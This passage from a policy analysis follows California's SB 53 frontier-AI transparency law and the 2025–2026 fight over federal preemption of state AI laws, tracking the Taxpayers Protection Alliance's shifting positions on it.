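
### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and its recommendations informed a new Wiener bill, SB 53. The Senate passed a version of it 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His office praised its "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

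SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is milder than SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener left out SB 1047's outside audits, shutdown requirement and general ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

SB 53 reserves the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It keeps SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations and, like SB 1047, doesn't consider whether a model is used in a hospital or a shop. Newsom had given both features as reasons for the veto, but he signed the new bill anyway. He had probably objected to how much SB 1047 demanded, although a year of expert advice could also have changed his mind. Mowshowitz had predicted that Newsom would turn to regulating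 uses of AI, but he was wrong about frontier models.

Searches found no TPA response to SB 53, even though it was the first American law of the kind SB 1047 would have been. In February 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He and TPA could both support a single set of national rules, but they would disagree about what those rules should contain.

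### What kind of federal standard?

In July 2025, TPA welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as "largely light-touch" (*TPA Celebrates the Introduction of the White House AI Plan*, 2025). On 21 November, it sent the White House a one-page paper asking it to work with Congress on a single federal standard. The announcement, *TPA Presses White House for Consistent Federal AI Standard in New One-Pager* (2025), stressed that the standard should be written into statute so that companies could rely on it to last.

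President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. TPA's reply, *Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI Framework* (2025), was partly critical. Londoño called the state patchwork an "existential threat" to the industry's development and approved of challenging state rules that were already unlawful. But he objected to withholding federal grants from states because of their AI laws, calling this a "weaponization" of funding. He also feared that giving the Federal Trade Commission a say over which AI outputs are "truthful" would threaten free speech.

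Londoño also urged the administration not to stretch the dormant Commerce Clause to attack state laws that are constitutional until Congress preempts them. Courts have inferred this doctrine from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce, and it bars states from unduly burdening that commerce even where Congress has passed no law. This was a significant concession, because the doctrine is the natural legal basis for TPA's complaint that AI services cross state borders. TPA's case against state regulation is thus mainly about policy, and the group accepts that states may pass bad AI laws until Congress stops them.

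In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a national AI standard in a long draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. TPA rejected it the next day in *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026). Williams said that a national standard must consist of "sensible, light-touch rules" and that the draft "utterly fails in this task". He objected to its repeal of Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and to a new duty on online platforms to prevent harm to minors. The Alliance for a Better Future, a supporter quoted in the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, called the draft the most complete proposal yet that could win the broad coalition a national standard requires.

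TPA thus preferred no new federal law to a heavy one, even though it called the alternative, leaving regulation to the states, an existential threat. This is consistent if a heavy federal law would do more damage than state laws, but TPA did not compare the two. TPA also changed how it described its main example of a harmful state bill. In its March statement, it said that New York legislation would make it "illegal for consumers to research" whether to see a doctor or lawyer. Two weeks later, in *Profile in Cowardice* (2026), it described what appears to be the same bill as one that would make AI developers liable for their models' professional advice. That liability might lead companies to block such questions, but it would not make it illegal for consumers to ask them.

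TPA much preferred the framework that the White House sent to Congress on 20 March, two days after Blackburn's draft. It praised the plan for combining preemption with faster permits for AI infrastructure and "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own fields, with no new AI regulator. Williams also signed a coalition letter on the framework, published by Independent Women (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an ally that had signed the January letter alongside TPA, was less pleased. It warned in *Trump's AI plan clears the field* that the federal government rarely removes state rules without planning to impose its own.

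### Where preemption stands

The most developed bipartisan proposal came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would preempt state laws for three years, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its first part deals with frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists definitions of "large frontier developer", "critical safety incident" and "frontier AI framework", all terms in SB 53. The draft borrowed from a state law, much as the California legislators had said Congress should, while proposing to preempt such laws.

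ABC News found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order. In late September, News From The States judged in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

Democrats won both chambers in those elections and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to survive the change, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight of the industry.
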